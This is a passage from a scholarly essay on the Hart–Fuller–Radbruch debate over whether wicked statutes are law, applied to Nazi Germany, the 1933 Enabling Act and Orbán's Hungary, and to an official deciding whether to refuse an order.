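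The 1934 act punished spiteful public statements about leading figures of the state or the party. A private remark counted as public if the speaker realized, or should have realized, that it would reach the public. Fuller pointed out that if the wife's report was enough to make the remark public, nobody could make a private remark. Only the justice minister could order a prosecution. The minister also decided which people counted as leading figures, with the consent of Hitler's representative. Even for a public remark, the act provided for imprisonment, not death.

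So the statutes did not plainly cover what the husband had done, and the one that came closer could not justify his sentence. Fuller asked how a postwar court was supposed to respect such statutes. It could study how Hitler's judges interpreted them and solemnly do the same, or read them by its own, quite different standards. He thought neither would have been more honest than saying that the statutes were not law.

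Hart and Fuller also disagreed about how to read rules. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where a judge simply applies the rule, and a penumbra of doubtful cases, where the judge must choose in light of some purpose. Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose a rule excludes vehicles from a park, and local patriots want to put a working army truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but we can't tell whether the rule forbids the memorial until we know what the rule is for.

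Hart's own theory should have made him suspicious of the tribunal, because a remark to one's wife at home is far from the core meaning of the statute's word "publicly." Hart might have answered that once all the courts read the statute more widely, the wider reading was the law. Fuller asked whether Hart was prepared to say that. It is an uncomfortable position, because the law would then be whatever frightened or fanatical judges had agreed to pretend it was.

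### When does a legal system stop being one?

Fuller saw a general failure behind the two statutes. He imagined a selfish king who issues commands with promises and threats but never finds out who has complied, so he often punishes the loyal and rewards the disobedient. The king then starts to pay attention, but mumbles his orders so badly that nobody knows what he wants. Either way, he can't achieve even his own selfish aims. Fuller argued that a ruler must meet certain demands of the craft of lawmaking to make any law, even bad law. He called these demands the inner morality of law, and later set out eight of them.

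Fuller argued that the Nazis had largely abandoned these demands. In the summer of 1934 they shot more than seventy people in an internal purge, and a few days later the cabinet passed a law that retroactively approved the killings without naming the dead. Their courts disregarded even Nazi statutes when it suited them, and the party could act in the streets when legal forms were inconvenient. Fuller thought that a legal system can exist to a greater or lesser degree, and that a dictatorship can depart so far from these demands that it no longer has one.

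Hart accepted that a legal system needs certain rules. Given what humans are like, a system without rules against violence and theft would be pointless, though people might do without them if they had shells like giant land crabs and drew their food from the air. He also granted that applying general rules means treating like cases alike, which is one part of justice. But a system could meet both requirements and still apply hideous laws with perfect impartiality, or protect masters and leave their slaves unprotected. In Hart's view, societies with such systems had law, and denying it would only restart the same argument.

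Fuller believed that coherence has more affinity with goodness than with evil, and that people who must explain their decisions tend to make better ones. He said that even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. As evidence, he claimed that legality had decayed most in the branches of German law with the most odious aims, while nothing comparable had happened in ordinary private law.

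Gross describes a development that doesn't fit the last part of this claim. Under the German Civil Code, a person could lose legal capacity, the ability to hold rights, only by dying. The Nazis left this provision unchanged, but scholars and judges decided that only members of the German people had legal capacity, and likened Jews to the dead. Private law had therefore decayed badly where Jews were concerned, but it had done so through judges who ignored the text, which is the association between cruelty and lawlessness that Fuller had in mind. That association might not hold for a regime with more careful lawyers.

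### Does a wicked law leave a dilemma at all?

Fuller thought that Hart's account of the moral choice posed by an evil statute made no sense. As Fuller understood it, a person must choose between a moral duty to obey the law, somehow created by an "amoral datum called law," and a duty to do what is right and decent. Fuller compared this to choosing between feeding a starving man and being "mimsy with the borogoves," words from a nonsense poem by Lewis Carroll. If law is only a fact about what officials have enacted, it is unclear why disobeying it would be a moral loss.

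This is a good objection to someone who believes that legal validity creates a duty by itself, but it isn't clear that Hart believed this. In the informer's case, he regretted sacrificing the principle against retroactive punishment, which he called a principle of morality, so he was weighing one moral claim against another. Hart accepted only a limited duty to obey the law, and Raz accepted none, so either could tell the person given the order that a sufficiently wicked statute has no moral claim on anybody. That person would still be in danger, but would not have to choose between conflicting moral duties.

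Fuller might have replied that this concedes too much. Officials who are loyal to the law in ordinary times need some account of what their loyalty is for, or they won't know when it should end. He held that order is worth having because it is good for something, and that justice is impossible without order. An official who understands loyalty in this way will apply plenty of foolish statutes, but will also notice when a regime stops providing what made loyalty reasonable. This account is more helpful to a conscientious civil servant than being told that law and morality are different. It is a weak test, though, and Fuller admitted that it yields no pat formula.

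### Why all three preferred a new statute

Despite these disagreements, Hart, Fuller and Radbruch wanted the same remedy. Fuller noted that Radbruch, too, would have preferred a retroactive statute against informers, and said he shared that preference. He denied that preferring a statute made Hart's position any purer. A retroactive statute also treats the old law as void for its own purposes, so the only question left was "who should do the dirty work, the courts or the legislature." Fuller wanted the legislature to do it because a special statute would mark a sharp break with the past and keep the cleanup separate from the normal work of judges. But he defended the courts for acting before there was one, since the relatives of the dead might otherwise have taken the law into their own hands.

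Germany had tried something like Hart's solution. Yasaki explains that the British, French and Soviet authorities let German courts in their zones apply Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied law on crimes against humanity, to informers retroactively. Many German lawyers attacked it for breaking the principle of no punishment without a prior law. In the American zone, German courts had only the code of 1871, which critics there thought was not enough. Open retroactivity therefore did not end the dispute. Hart would perhaps not have minded, because people were at least arguing about the principle they were giving up.

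Fuller was also wary of Radbruch's appeal to a "higher law." He thought that lawyers who had learned that "law is law" could imagine escaping one law only by setting another against it, and he suspected that the idea of a higher law was itself a late product of German positivism. He thought the courts could have rejected the worst Nazi statutes for failing as law, without claiming to know a higher law.

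### Could the court have convicted without calling anything void?

In 1952 Germany's Federal Supreme Court heard a very similar case about another informer. Dyzenhaus, drawing on Pappe's article, relates that the presiding judge of the court-martial had warned the informer that the accused faced death, that she did not have to testify under oath, and that there was probably too little proof unless she did. She insisted on going ahead. After the war a lower court acquitted her, and the Federal Supreme Court quashed the acquittal.

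The court held that the court-martial had broken the law of its own time. The higher Nazi courts had read "publicly" very widely, but even they required the speaker to have reason to expect that the listener might repeat the remark, and a husband does not normally expect this of his wife. The court-martial also had discretion over the sentence, and death was out of all proportion to a private remark that could hardly have hurt military morale. It had reached its decision because of political pressure to silence critics, not because of the statute. The informer was therefore an accessory to a crime. The court did not believe that she had innocently trusted the tribunal, because ordinary Germans had known well what such tribunals were for.

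Hart had three options because he assumed that the husband's sentence was lawful under the Nazi statutes. The Federal Supreme Court questioned whether it was, which made a conviction possible without a new statute and without calling the old one void. In a later note, Fuller doubted that this was a sensible way to treat such statutes. He thought it odd to read them by postwar standards and out of place to puzzle over such vague phrases. Dyzenhaus replies that a judge in 1944 could have relied on the same standards, because the code of 1871 and the established principles of criminal law had survived into the Nazi years. The whole hierarchy of courts would have been against that judge, but he would have had a legal reason to give.

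Dyzenhaus concludes from the case that Hart's advice is too simple for citizens and seems not to apply to judges at all. A law-abiding citizen in 1944 would have known that such tribunals did not try people according to law, and so did not face a simple choice between law and conscience. In Hart's later theory, a legal system exists only as long as judges accept a common standard for identifying valid rules and apply the rules that meet it. A judge who admits that a rule is valid but won't apply it because it is immoral has stopped acting as a judge. Fuller had made a similar complaint, that "moral confusion reaches its height" when a court refuses to apply what it admits is law. Dyzenhaus adds that Hart can't consistently want Nazi judges to refuse evil statutes and then object when postwar judges refuse them. This last point seems too quick, because a judge who refuses to condemn a man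 for criticizing Hitler sends nobody to prison, and Hart's worry about retroactive punishment arises only when a judge imprisons an informer by refusing to let the informer rely on the statute.

Mertens suggests that Hart's separation of law and morality cannot stand once we ask what judges should do with wicked criminal statutes. The weaker criticism that Hart gave judges little guidance may be enough, because a judge can have a moral duty to resign rather than apply a statute that is still law. Resigning was apparently possible under the Nazis. Pappe observed that judges who had fallen out of favor with the regime usually saved themselves by resigning, which makes Radbruch's plea of necessity on judges' behalf look weaker.

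### Whose morality?

Hart also warned that a judge can decide intelligently and purposefully without having a good purpose. Nazi judges, for example, could choose whatever sentence would best terrorize the public. Fuller took him to mean that people who want more morality in the law may not like the morality they get. He answered that a judge with evil aims would be more likely to hide behind the claim that "law is law" than to invoke a higher law openly.

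According to Gross, conservative German judges in the 1920s appealed to rights above the constitution to resist the statutes of a democratic republic that they disliked. After 1933, Nazi jurists dismissed the separation of law and morality as a liberal prejudice and wanted judges to follow the "healthy sentiment of the people", as Hitler expressed it. Courts then treated the older statutes loosely and the new ones strictly. Gross mainly disputes the belief, which Hart and Fuller shared with Radbruch, that positivism had dominated German legal thought before the Nazis. But the same evidence is also a problem for anyone who wants officials to test statutes against justice, because some officials will have a vile idea of justice.

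Hart's alternative doesn't remove this danger, since a person with vile ideas can also announce that a decent law is too evil to obey. But that person speaks only for himself. When a court declares that a statute was never law, it changes everybody's legal position, and if the court is wrong, people lose rights they thought they had.

Most legal philosophers believe that Hart made the stronger case. Lacey agrees that he "won the war," but thinks Fuller was at a disadvantage because he had to reply on Hart's terms. Hart had made the debate about analyzing concepts, while Fuller's best work was on how legal institutions and procedures operate, and Fuller used less of that work than he could have. Somebody who has to respond to an order needs some of both approaches. It helps to know that calling a decree valid doesn't settle whether to obey it, and to know whether the courts behind the decree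 still follow their own rules.

### Three ways to refuse

Suppose the ministry's engineer, from the earlier example, decides not to list the people who have called an opposition party. The engineer should first read the statute closely, as Fuller and the Federal Supreme Court did with the Nazi statutes. If the order goes beyond what the statute authorizes, the engineer can refuse on grounds that Hart, Fuller and Radbruch would all accept. They disagree when the statute does authorize the order.

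Following Radbruch, the engineer would say, "This is not law." The engineer would not have to admit breaking any law, could claim to be more faithful to the law than the ministry is, and could still speak as an official. But the engineer would have to argue that the injustice is intolerable or that the lawmakers deliberately betrayed equality, and the ministry's own lawyers would probably hear this argument first.

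Following Hart, the engineer would say, "This is law, and I will not do it." The engineer can say this without winning an argument about the concept of law, and the ministry can't answer by producing the statute, because the engineer has already accepted that it is law. The engineer also concedes that the ministry may have a legal right to punish the refusal. A private company that held a key to computing power could take this position openly. If Dyzenhaus is right about judges, a regulator that held one would find it harder, because an official whose whole job is to apply valid rules can hardly keep it while announcing that he won't apply one. To be consistent, the official might have to refuse and resign, which would leave the key to a successor.

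Following Fuller, the engineer would say, "This has failed to become law." As evidence, the engineer would point out that the government never published the decree, or that it approved the searches only after they had taken place, or that the courts ignore the limits in the text. A colleague who detests the opposition party could accept all this, because none of it depends on whether the searches are just. However, one secret decree would not show that the country had lost its legal system, as Fuller thought Germany had. And if the ministry publishes a clear statute in advance and follows it, the engineer will have very little evidence.

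## Can Fuller's tests of legality catch a power grab carried out by statute?

In his 1958 reply to Hart, Fuller only sketched the demands that a ruler must meet to make law. He gave the full list in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where a king named Rex tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists these failures, each of which corresponds to one requirement. The ministry that wants an engineer to search telephone records could meet all eight requirements.

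| Requirement | How the ministry could fail it |
|---|---|
| Generality | It has no rule about call records, and the minister decides each request separately. |
| Publicity | It keeps the rule in a safe. |
| Prospectivity | A rule made in March punishes companies for deleting records in January. |
| Clarity | The rule covers "unhealthy communication." |
| Consistency | One section orders companies to delete records after a month, and another orders them to hand over a year's worth. |
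| Possibility of compliance | Companies must deliver within an hour what takes a week to compile. |
| Stability | The rule changes so often that nobody can learn it. |
| Congruence | The rule requires a judge's warrant, but the police never get one and the courts don't mind. |

Rex's subjects stayed loyal throughout his reign, but Fuller thought they were only respecting whoever was in charge, because Rex had made no law for them to be loyal to. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022) connects Fuller's tests of legality with the duty to obey. On Fuller's view, a government that publishes a rule in effect undertakes to judge people by it, and if it abandons that undertaking completely, nothing is left to support the citizen's duty to follow the rule. Someone who refuses an order on this ground is claiming that the government has abandoned its undertaking.

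### Why Fuller thought legality comes in degrees

No government meets all eight requirements perfectly, and Fuller did not think one should always try. He imagined a statute that makes a marriage valid only if the form carries a special stamp. The printing press breaks down, so couples marry without stamps. A later statute that validates their marriages is retroactive, but it is also the decent thing to do. Fuller thought only publicity could easily become a strict duty. The other requirements are more like the standards of a craft, which people meet well or badly, and Luban (2000), in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, reads the whole list as a professional ethics for lawmakers. In Fuller's view, a country loses its legal system only if it fails one requirement totally or most of them badly.

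In July 1934, a German statute retroactively legalized the killing of the storm troopers' leader Ernst Röhm and more than seventy others. Statutes that repair past irregularities are common, and Fuller noted that American legislatures pass them too, but he worried about what this one did to the rest of German law. He imagined a monarch who leaves his country in anarchy, declares everything that has happened to be legal, and promises to do the same every six months. Nobody would call that a legal system. One such statute does not put a country in that position, but a government that has turned murders into lawful executions after the event may do so again, and that possibility threatens every other law. Hitler later said that he had been the supreme court of the German people during the purge, and Fuller thought this was no overstatement if one took the July law seriously.

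There were also rumors of secret statutes, and Radbruch mentioned a report that one of them had made the mass killings in the camps lawful. Fuller asked whether anyone would seriously want postwar courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws to determine what rights people had had. He added that secrecy affected published statutes too, since an unpublished instruction could give any of them an outrageous meaning. But he conceded that probably every modern state has some trouble with unpublished directives, which officials often issue in good faith as internal matters. A healthy democracy might well classify an order about military AI, so a keyholder could not treat secrecy alone as a sign that law had broken down. It would be more alarming if the rule meant to authorize the order were also secret.

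### The poisoner and the knife

In his 1965 review of the book, Hart argued that Fuller had mistaken efficiency for morality. He wrote that poisoners also have principles, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit, but nobody would call these the morality of poisoning. Hart had already said in *The Concept of Law* that he could accept a necessary connection between law and morality if it meant only that law must meet requirements like Fuller's, but that a system could unfortunately meet them and still be very wicked. *Declaring Law* (2025) gives the objection some support by comparing the requirements with Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how speakers make themselves understood and which a person can follow perfectly while making a threat.

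Raz first compared the rule of law to sharpness in a knife, which is a good quality whether the owner wants to cut bread or stab someone. Jotwell describes this early view as a narrow one in which the rule of law mainly limits dangers that law itself creates. In Raz's later view, which Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes, the rule of law helps to ensure that a government acts "with the manifest intention of serving the interests of the governed." An openly predatory regime would fail this test even if its statutes were well drafted. But honest mistakes about the public interest don't count as violations, so a critic has to show that the mistake was not honest. Few regimes make that easy to show, and Radbruch's disavowal clause raises the same difficulty.

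Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, strengthened the objection by arguing that wicked rulers often have selfish reasons to meet Fuller's requirements. Large-scale repression needs many officials, and they all know what to do when the rules are clear. Subjects also obey more readily if they know obedience will keep them safe.

Nigel Simmonds replied that a ruler who cares only about staying in power has no good reason to limit violence to people who have broken a published rule. Attacking a few law-abiding critics will frighten many others away from legal opposition. On Kramer's view, such attacks weaken the incentive to obey, but this effect may be small. If the police arrest 40 percent of people who break the rules and 2 percent of critics who follow them, obeying is still much safer, but every critic has reason to fear arrest.

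The Nazis' conduct fits Simmonds's view that repression tends to undermine legality. Apartheid South Africa is the usual counterexample, since its parliament published its racial statutes and its courts applied them for decades. Even there, the 1950 act that classified people by race defined a white person partly by appearance and general acceptance, which left officials to decide difficult cases largely by how a person looked. Simmonds therefore seems right about the tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that a wicked regime will fail Fuller's tests.

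His argument is also about rulers who are already secure enough to use terror. A ruler who is still acquiring power needs judges, civil servants and foreign lenders to cooperate, and many of them will do so only while the procedure looks correct. Kramer's reasons for compliance are strongest during this period, which is also when a refusal could do the most good.

### The Enabling Act of 1933

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In the elections of March 5, the Nazis won 44 percent of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament, according to EBSCO's *Enabling Act of 1933*. Hitler wanted his cabinet to be able to make laws without parliament, which required changing the constitution. According to Brief History, such a change needed at least two-thirds of the members present and two-thirds of the votes in favor.

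The resulting act, translated in *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* from German History in Documents and Images, has five short articles. The cabinet may enact laws, and these may override the constitution, except that they must leave intact both the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber representing the German states. The president's powers remain unchanged. The cabinet must publish its laws in the official gazette. The act expires on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaces the present one.

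The text of the Enabling Act does well on Fuller's tests. It lays down a rule, which the government published the day after the vote. It is clear, is not retroactive, and demands nothing impossible. It doesn't contradict the constitution because it provides that cabinet laws may override the constitution. It also has an expiry date. However, cabinet laws take effect the day after publication "unless otherwise specified," which leaves room for retroactive ones. Stability is also doubtful, since the cabinet could rewrite almost any other law overnight. But these are worries about what the cabinet might do later, and Hitler assured the Reichstag that he would use the power only in emergencies.

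The clear failure was in how the government got the act passed. US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* reports that the Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, and stationed members of the SA and SS, the party's armed branches, in the chamber. According to Brief History, the Communists had lost their seats under the Reichstag Fire Decree, an emergency measure from the previous month. German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted* calls their exclusion illegal. Even without them, Hitler's coalition was 31 votes short, so he negotiated with the Catholic Center Party. Its leaders did not trust his word and asked for a written promise that he would respect the president's veto. The party then voted for the act, though the promised letter never came.

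Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* gives the result as 444 to 94. If all 107 excluded deputies had attended and voted no, the act would still have passed, with 444 of 645 votes, or about 69 percent, just over the required two-thirds. The arrests alone therefore did not decide the outcome. But the act would have failed if 15 deputies had also switched from yes to no, and the Center Party alone had more than 70. Its deputies voted with armed Nazis in the room, after a speech in which Hitler offered a choice "between war or peace." We cannot tell from the vote totals how they would have voted if nobody had threatened them.

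The legal objection holds whether or not the government would have won, because the constitution required a vote by the members the people had elected. A court likewise can't skip a trial because it expects the jury to convict. In Fuller's terms, the government's breach was a failure of congruence, because officials did not follow the announced rules. He usually applied the idea to how police and courts treat citizens, but the procedure for amending a constitution is also an announced rule.

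Someone who received an order under the act could not have found this failure in the gazette, where the act opens with a declaration that it meets the requirements for a constitutional amendment. The Supreme Court accepted the vote and overlooked the missing deputies. According to the Holocaust Memorial Museum, most judges were convinced that the process was legitimate and did not understand why the Nazis spoke of a revolution. One of them, Erich Schultze, explained that the word referred to Hitler's new ideas, not to an overthrow of the established order.

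Fifteen months later the cabinet used its new lawmaking power to approve the Röhm killings. In the same year it abolished the Reichsrat and merged the presidency with Hitler's office, although the Enabling Act had protected both. It had some legal cover even for this, because a Reichstag that now consisted almost entirely of Nazis had given it power to make new constitutional law. Much of what the Nazis did in 1934 fails Fuller's tests, but by then only people with weapons could still have stopped them.

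### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary remade the country's legal order without needing to arrest anyone. In *Autocratic Legalism*, the Princeton sociologist and legal scholar Scheppele (2018) describes how his party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in 2010 with 53 percent of the vote. A single two-thirds vote of the one-chamber parliament could amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change any law in the country. In one term it wrote a new constitution and thousands of pages of other laws. Scheppele calls this an autocratic revolution carried out "with exquisite legal precision."

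One of the laws lowered the retirement age for judges. In Hungary the most senior judges usually ran the courts, so this opened up nearly half of the presidencies of the lower courts. Taken alone, the statute meets Fuller's standards almost perfectly. It applied to every judge of a certain age, and the government published it in advance. It was clear, judges could comply by retiring, and officials enforced it as written. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2012 that the change was unlawful age discrimination, but that is an objection to the law's content. By then the government had also filled many of the vacancies.

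Orbán also added judges to the Constitutional Court, which gave his party control of it. At the same time, he let individuals bring complaints there about violations of their rights. The extra cases would require more judges, so critics could not easily tell whether he was packing the court or giving it resources it needed.

The new election law combined rules from respectable democracies. American states draw electoral districts to favor one party, but they must keep the districts nearly equal in size. Germany lets districts vary by up to 15 percent above or below the average, but it allocates seats so that each party's share of them matches its share of the national vote. Scheppele explains that a government can steal an election by combining the American practice with the German one and leaving out both safeguards.

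Suppose two parties compete for 100 districts of equal size, and whoever wins a district gets its seat. If the boundaries are as unfair as possible, one party can take 51 seats with about 25.5 percent of the vote, by barely winning 51 districts and getting no votes in the rest. If half the districts are instead 15 percent smaller than average and half 15 percent larger, the party can take 51 seats with only about 22 percent, by barely winning all the small districts and one large one. Under Germany's proportional rule, 22 percent of the vote would bring roughly 22 percent of the seats, however the districts were drawn. In Hungary's 2014 election, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote than before.

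The Hungarian program does worst on stability, because few people can keep up with thousands of pages of new law. But any government that came to power promising sweeping reform would have the same problem. Congruence could also fail later if the new judges stopped enforcing limits on the government, but nobody could have proved when they were appointed that they would stop.

### Why the sequence gets through

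Six of Fuller's eight requirements can be checked by looking at a single law and, in some cases, at how officials apply it. Only consistency and stability require a comparison with other laws. These two tests do little to catch a well-planned takeover, because its laws are consistent with one another and the danger comes from how well they work together.

The order in which the laws pass matters too. A constitutional court might have struck down the election law, but by the time a government passes such a law, it may already have changed the court. The court then upholds the law, and so the highest authority confirms that officials are following the rules. The Loop's *Autocratic legalism* makes the related point that checklists for measuring the rule of law are designed to detect courts that have stopped working, and miss countries where the courts still work but some of the judges got their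 jobs in dubious ways. Scheppele had given the same warning in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), subtitled "Why governance checklists do not work."

Fuller warned in 1958 that lawmakers who draft their statutes cunningly enough can stay "within the frame of the constitution" while weakening the very institutions that the constitution set up. His example was President Franklin Roosevelt's proposal in the 1930s to add justices to the US Supreme Court, though he thought it only suggested the danger. He wrote that no constitution enforces itself and that people who live under one must work with it, "not against it or around it."

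This is good advice, but it isn't one of Fuller's eight requirements. Anyone deciding whether a statute works around the constitution has to know what the constitution is for. Fuller was happy to ask about a law's purpose, as he did with the rule against vehicles in a park. But a refusal based on the constitution's purpose loses the main attraction of his list, which is that people who disagree about politics can still agree that a decree was secret or retroactive.

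Scheppele's own test is about purpose. She distinguishes legalism, which requires only that lawmakers follow the procedure, from liberal constitutionalism, which also requires that voters remain able to choose and remove their leaders. So she would look at the whole program and ask whether it weakens the institutions that can check the leader or hold him to account. Hungary fails this test, because its courts, media, prosecutors and election commission all lost their independence within a few years. The Enabling Act would have been suspect from the first day. But the test takes more judgment than Fuller's list. Orbán could defend almost all his laws by naming a respectable democracy with a similar one, and Scheppele admits that the comparison was sometimes accurate. A keyholder applying the test would have to study years of legislation about courts and elections before deciding on an order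 about computer chips.

Even a careful reading of the whole program can lead to a wrong prediction. In 2018 Scheppele thought Hungary was less likely than Poland to recover, because Hungary's media were monopolized and its democratic opposition was completely ineffective. But Orbán lost an election in 2026. The summary of her essay "How Viktor Orbán Loses" in Journal of Democracy's *Kim Lane Scheppele* explains that the opposition leader Péter Magyar overcame the rigged system and used it against Orbán, who had built it. Orbán still did real damage, and European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary* lists reforming the constitutional court, restoring judicial checks and changing the election law as her first priorities for repair. An official who refused an order in 2014 because Orbán had rigged the elections would have had good evidence, but the 2026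 result shows that the official would have been wrong to believe no election could ever remove him.

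## Does believing that an unjust statute is not law make refusal more likely?

In his 1946 essay, Radbruch wrote that positivism, with its belief that a law is a law, had "rendered the German judiciary defenseless against arbitrary and criminal laws." If he was right, officials who believe that a monstrous statute is not law should be more likely to refuse an order to carry it out. That would be a practical reason to teach officials his formula, whatever philosophers decide about the concept of law.

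Hart saw "an extraordinary naïveté" in the view that Germans had become subservient to the state because they thought an immoral law could still be law. Bentham and his followers had held the same belief, and they were liberal reformers. Hart wanted to know what else about Germany had made the slogan "law is law" sinister there.

Fuller partly supported Radbruch. He wrote that positivism had a standing in Germany that it had in no other country, so German lawyers were ready to accept as law anything the government printed and called law. Hitler also took power cautiously, through legal forms, and the lawyers and judges best placed to resist him at that stage hardly tried. Fuller saw nothing absurd in the suggestion that the profession's attitudes had helped the Nazis. This is a weaker claim than Radbruch's, which was that positivism had left German jurists defenseless. But both men assumed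 that German jurists were positivists, which Gross and other scholars dispute.

### How positivist were German jurists?

In *Accommodating Nazi Tyranny?*, Morris (2016) calls Radbruch's account of the judges "simply wrong." Morris, a defense lawyer and legal historian, draws on several decades of German scholarship to argue that Nazi legal doctrine was hostile to positivism. He argues that judges went along with the regime because they sympathized with its ideology, and that they used their discretion in line with it.

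Positivism had eminent defenders in the Weimar Republic, including Kelsen and Radbruch himself, but law professors such as Erich Kaufmann had attacked it since the early 1920s. Judges often didn't behave like positivists either. In 1924 an association of Supreme Court judges warned the government that courts might refuse to apply a planned law against adjusting debts for inflation. Fritz Bauer, a Jewish Social Democrat whom the Nazis had persecuted, later cited such conduct against Radbruch. According to Morris, Bauer thought the judges of the Nazi era must have known they were doing wrong, because in the Weimar years they had often twisted statutes they disliked to mean the opposite.

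After 1933, German judges often stretched statutes in the regime's favor. Some courts, for example, read "publicly" to cover a remark between husband and wife. A 1935 law prohibited extramarital intercourse between Jews and people "of German blood," and the next year the Supreme Court held that "intercourse" included other sexual acts. The government encouraged such readings by amending the criminal code in 1935 so that judges could punish an act that no statute covered if it deserved punishment according to the basic idea of some statute and "healthy popular feeling." A judge who used this provision was obeying a statute, but the statute required him to consider popular feeling as well as written law.

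The justice ministry was also willing to override court judgments. One court sentenced Markus Luftglass, an elderly Jewish man, to two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler demanded his death, and within five days Franz Schlegelberger, the acting justice minister, reported that he had handed Luftglass over to the Gestapo for execution. Anyone who sincerely believed that a law is a law would have left him in prison.

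Radbruch's defenders can reply that Nazi officials did judge validity without regard to moral merit, because they treated Hitler's will as the source of law. That is positivism in a loose sense. But if a positivist is just someone who accepts whatever the man in power wants, calling German judges positivists describes their obedience without explaining it. As Morris writes, their problem was obedience to dictatorial rule, not to statutes.

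### The judge who tried to stop the killings

Historians have found one judge who used his office to subvert Nazi rule. Lothar Kreyssig was a low-ranking judge in Brandenburg and the legal guardian of patients in mental institutions. In early summer 1940 he realized, from documents that crossed his desk, that the authorities were taking his wards away and murdering them. This was part of the secret program now known as T4.

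Kreyssig wrote to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, that the killings violated God's law and had no basis in any statute. He asked prosecutors to charge Philipp Bouhler, the official in charge of the program, with murder. In August he ordered seven institutions not to transfer any of his wards without his permission. Gürtner summoned him in November and showed him a photocopy of a short letter in which Hitler had authorized the program. Kreyssig answered that even faultless legislation could not turn injustice into justice. Gürtner told him that a judge who did not accept Hitler's will as the foundation of law could not stay in office, and Kreyssig retired on a full pension. He was the only one of about 1,400 guardian judges who had claimed that such transfers needed his approval.

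Morris argues that the appeals to natural law achieved nothing and that the ministry feared only the argument from positive law. One of its senior officials showed Kreyssig a draft statute, apparently to see whether it would satisfy him. Gürtner first tried to persuade Kreyssig that the existing law did not require a guardian's approval, and ended the discussion only when Kreyssig rejected Hitler's authority altogether. Morris thinks that Kreyssig could have obstructed the program for a little longer if he had kept to the statutes.

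This seems right about which argument worked, but the question here is what makes people refuse, and Morris says that religious faith moved Kreyssig to act. Nearly every other guardian judge could have made the same statutory argument, and none did. The case therefore gives Radbruch some support on motive, though it is only one case, and Kreyssig's religious conviction long predated the published formula. The statutory argument was also available only because Hitler refused to issue a law on the killings. If the draft had become law, Kreyssig would have faced a legalized order and lost the argument that worried the ministry.

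### What the history can show about cause

The testimony that supports Radbruch is suspect because the witnesses had a motive to give it. If positivism had left the judges unable to oppose unjust statutes, they were less to blame, as Radbruch himself concluded. According to Morris, former Nazi judges welcomed the argument as a godsend and announced that they had discovered natural law. Radbruch's plea of necessity on their behalf is also weak, because the regime executed only two judges, both for resistance rather than for their rulings.

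Radbruch was sincere, but he had little direct evidence. He did not study court proceedings during the Nazi years. The German law professor Manfred Walther, whom Morris follows here, suggests that Radbruch had come to regret his own earlier positivism and then attributed it to the judges. Radbruch also misread some of the documents he did have. In 1947 he cited Gürtner's letter of July 1940 as a positivist's fruitless protest against killing without a law. But Gürtner was trying to get Hitler to issue a law authorizing and regulating the killings, and he later insisted that officials comply without one.

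Some positivists refused. Gerhard Anschütz, who had written the standard commentary on the Weimar constitution, asked to retire in 1933 because he could not in good conscience teach the new regime's constitutional law. Radbruch argued in a lecture published in France in 1934 that nobody can prove a natural law, then defended positivism, democracy and the rule of law together. But Carl Schmitt, one of positivism's best-known critics, joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended the Röhm killings the next year. A jurist's view of positivism therefore did not by itself determine whether he complied or refused.

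A smaller effect could still have existed. The regime had dismissed Jewish and Social Democratic judges, and most of those who remained had other reasons to comply, such as ambition, fear or agreement. If belief in Radbruch's formula had doubled the number of guardian judges who acted as Kreyssig did, there would have been two instead of one, and no historian could tell that from chance. Finding such an effect would require comparing people who differ in their beliefs about law and in little else.

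### Do people think that a wicked statute is law?

Experiments can make cleaner comparisons, but most so far have examined how people classify statutes. In *The Folk Concept of Law*, Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020) ran three studies, expecting ordinary people to side with the positivists. In the first, 218 students at Maynooth University in Ireland who had not taken legal philosophy read about an imaginary country called Figuria. Its constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to legislate and mentions no individual rights. Out of a belief in white supremacy, the assembly bans interracial marriage, following the correct procedure.

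The students rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. The first was that there is a sense in which the statute is law. The second was that, if you think about what it really means to be a law, the statute is not truly a law. A positivist should agree with the first and reject the second. The average ratings were 4.16 and 4.50, so the students as a group were undecided about the first and leaned toward agreeing with the second.

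The second study gave each of 172 more students one immoral statute, such as compulsory sterilization of people with below-average IQ, and one harmless one, such as random tax audits. The third recruited 300 people online, half from the political left and half from the right, and asked about divisive statutes on matters such as immigration and drugs. Flanagan and Hannikainen then sorted the answers by the concept of law they implied.

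| What the answers implied about the statute | Grossly unjust statutes | Merely controversial statutes |
|---|---|---|
| It is law without qualification | 26% | 57% |
| It is law in one sense but not truly law | 30% | 23% |
| It is not law in any sense | 35% | 12% |
| Unclear | 10% | 8% |

This roughly matches what Radbruch's formula would predict, since people mostly accepted statutes they might merely dislike and balked at grossly unjust ones. The middle answer resembles how people talk about scientists. Someone who runs experiments for a living but does not care about the results is a scientist in one sense, though many people would say this person is not really a scientist.

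The effect looks smaller in the average ratings than in the percentages. On the second study's seven-point scale, average agreement that a statute was "not truly a law" was 4.74 for immoral statutes and 3.74 for harmless ones. A reviewer in Jotwell questioned whether the students had judged by Figuria's constitution. Ireland's constitution protects individual rights, and a student who had that in mind could call the marriage ban invalid on purely positivist grounds.

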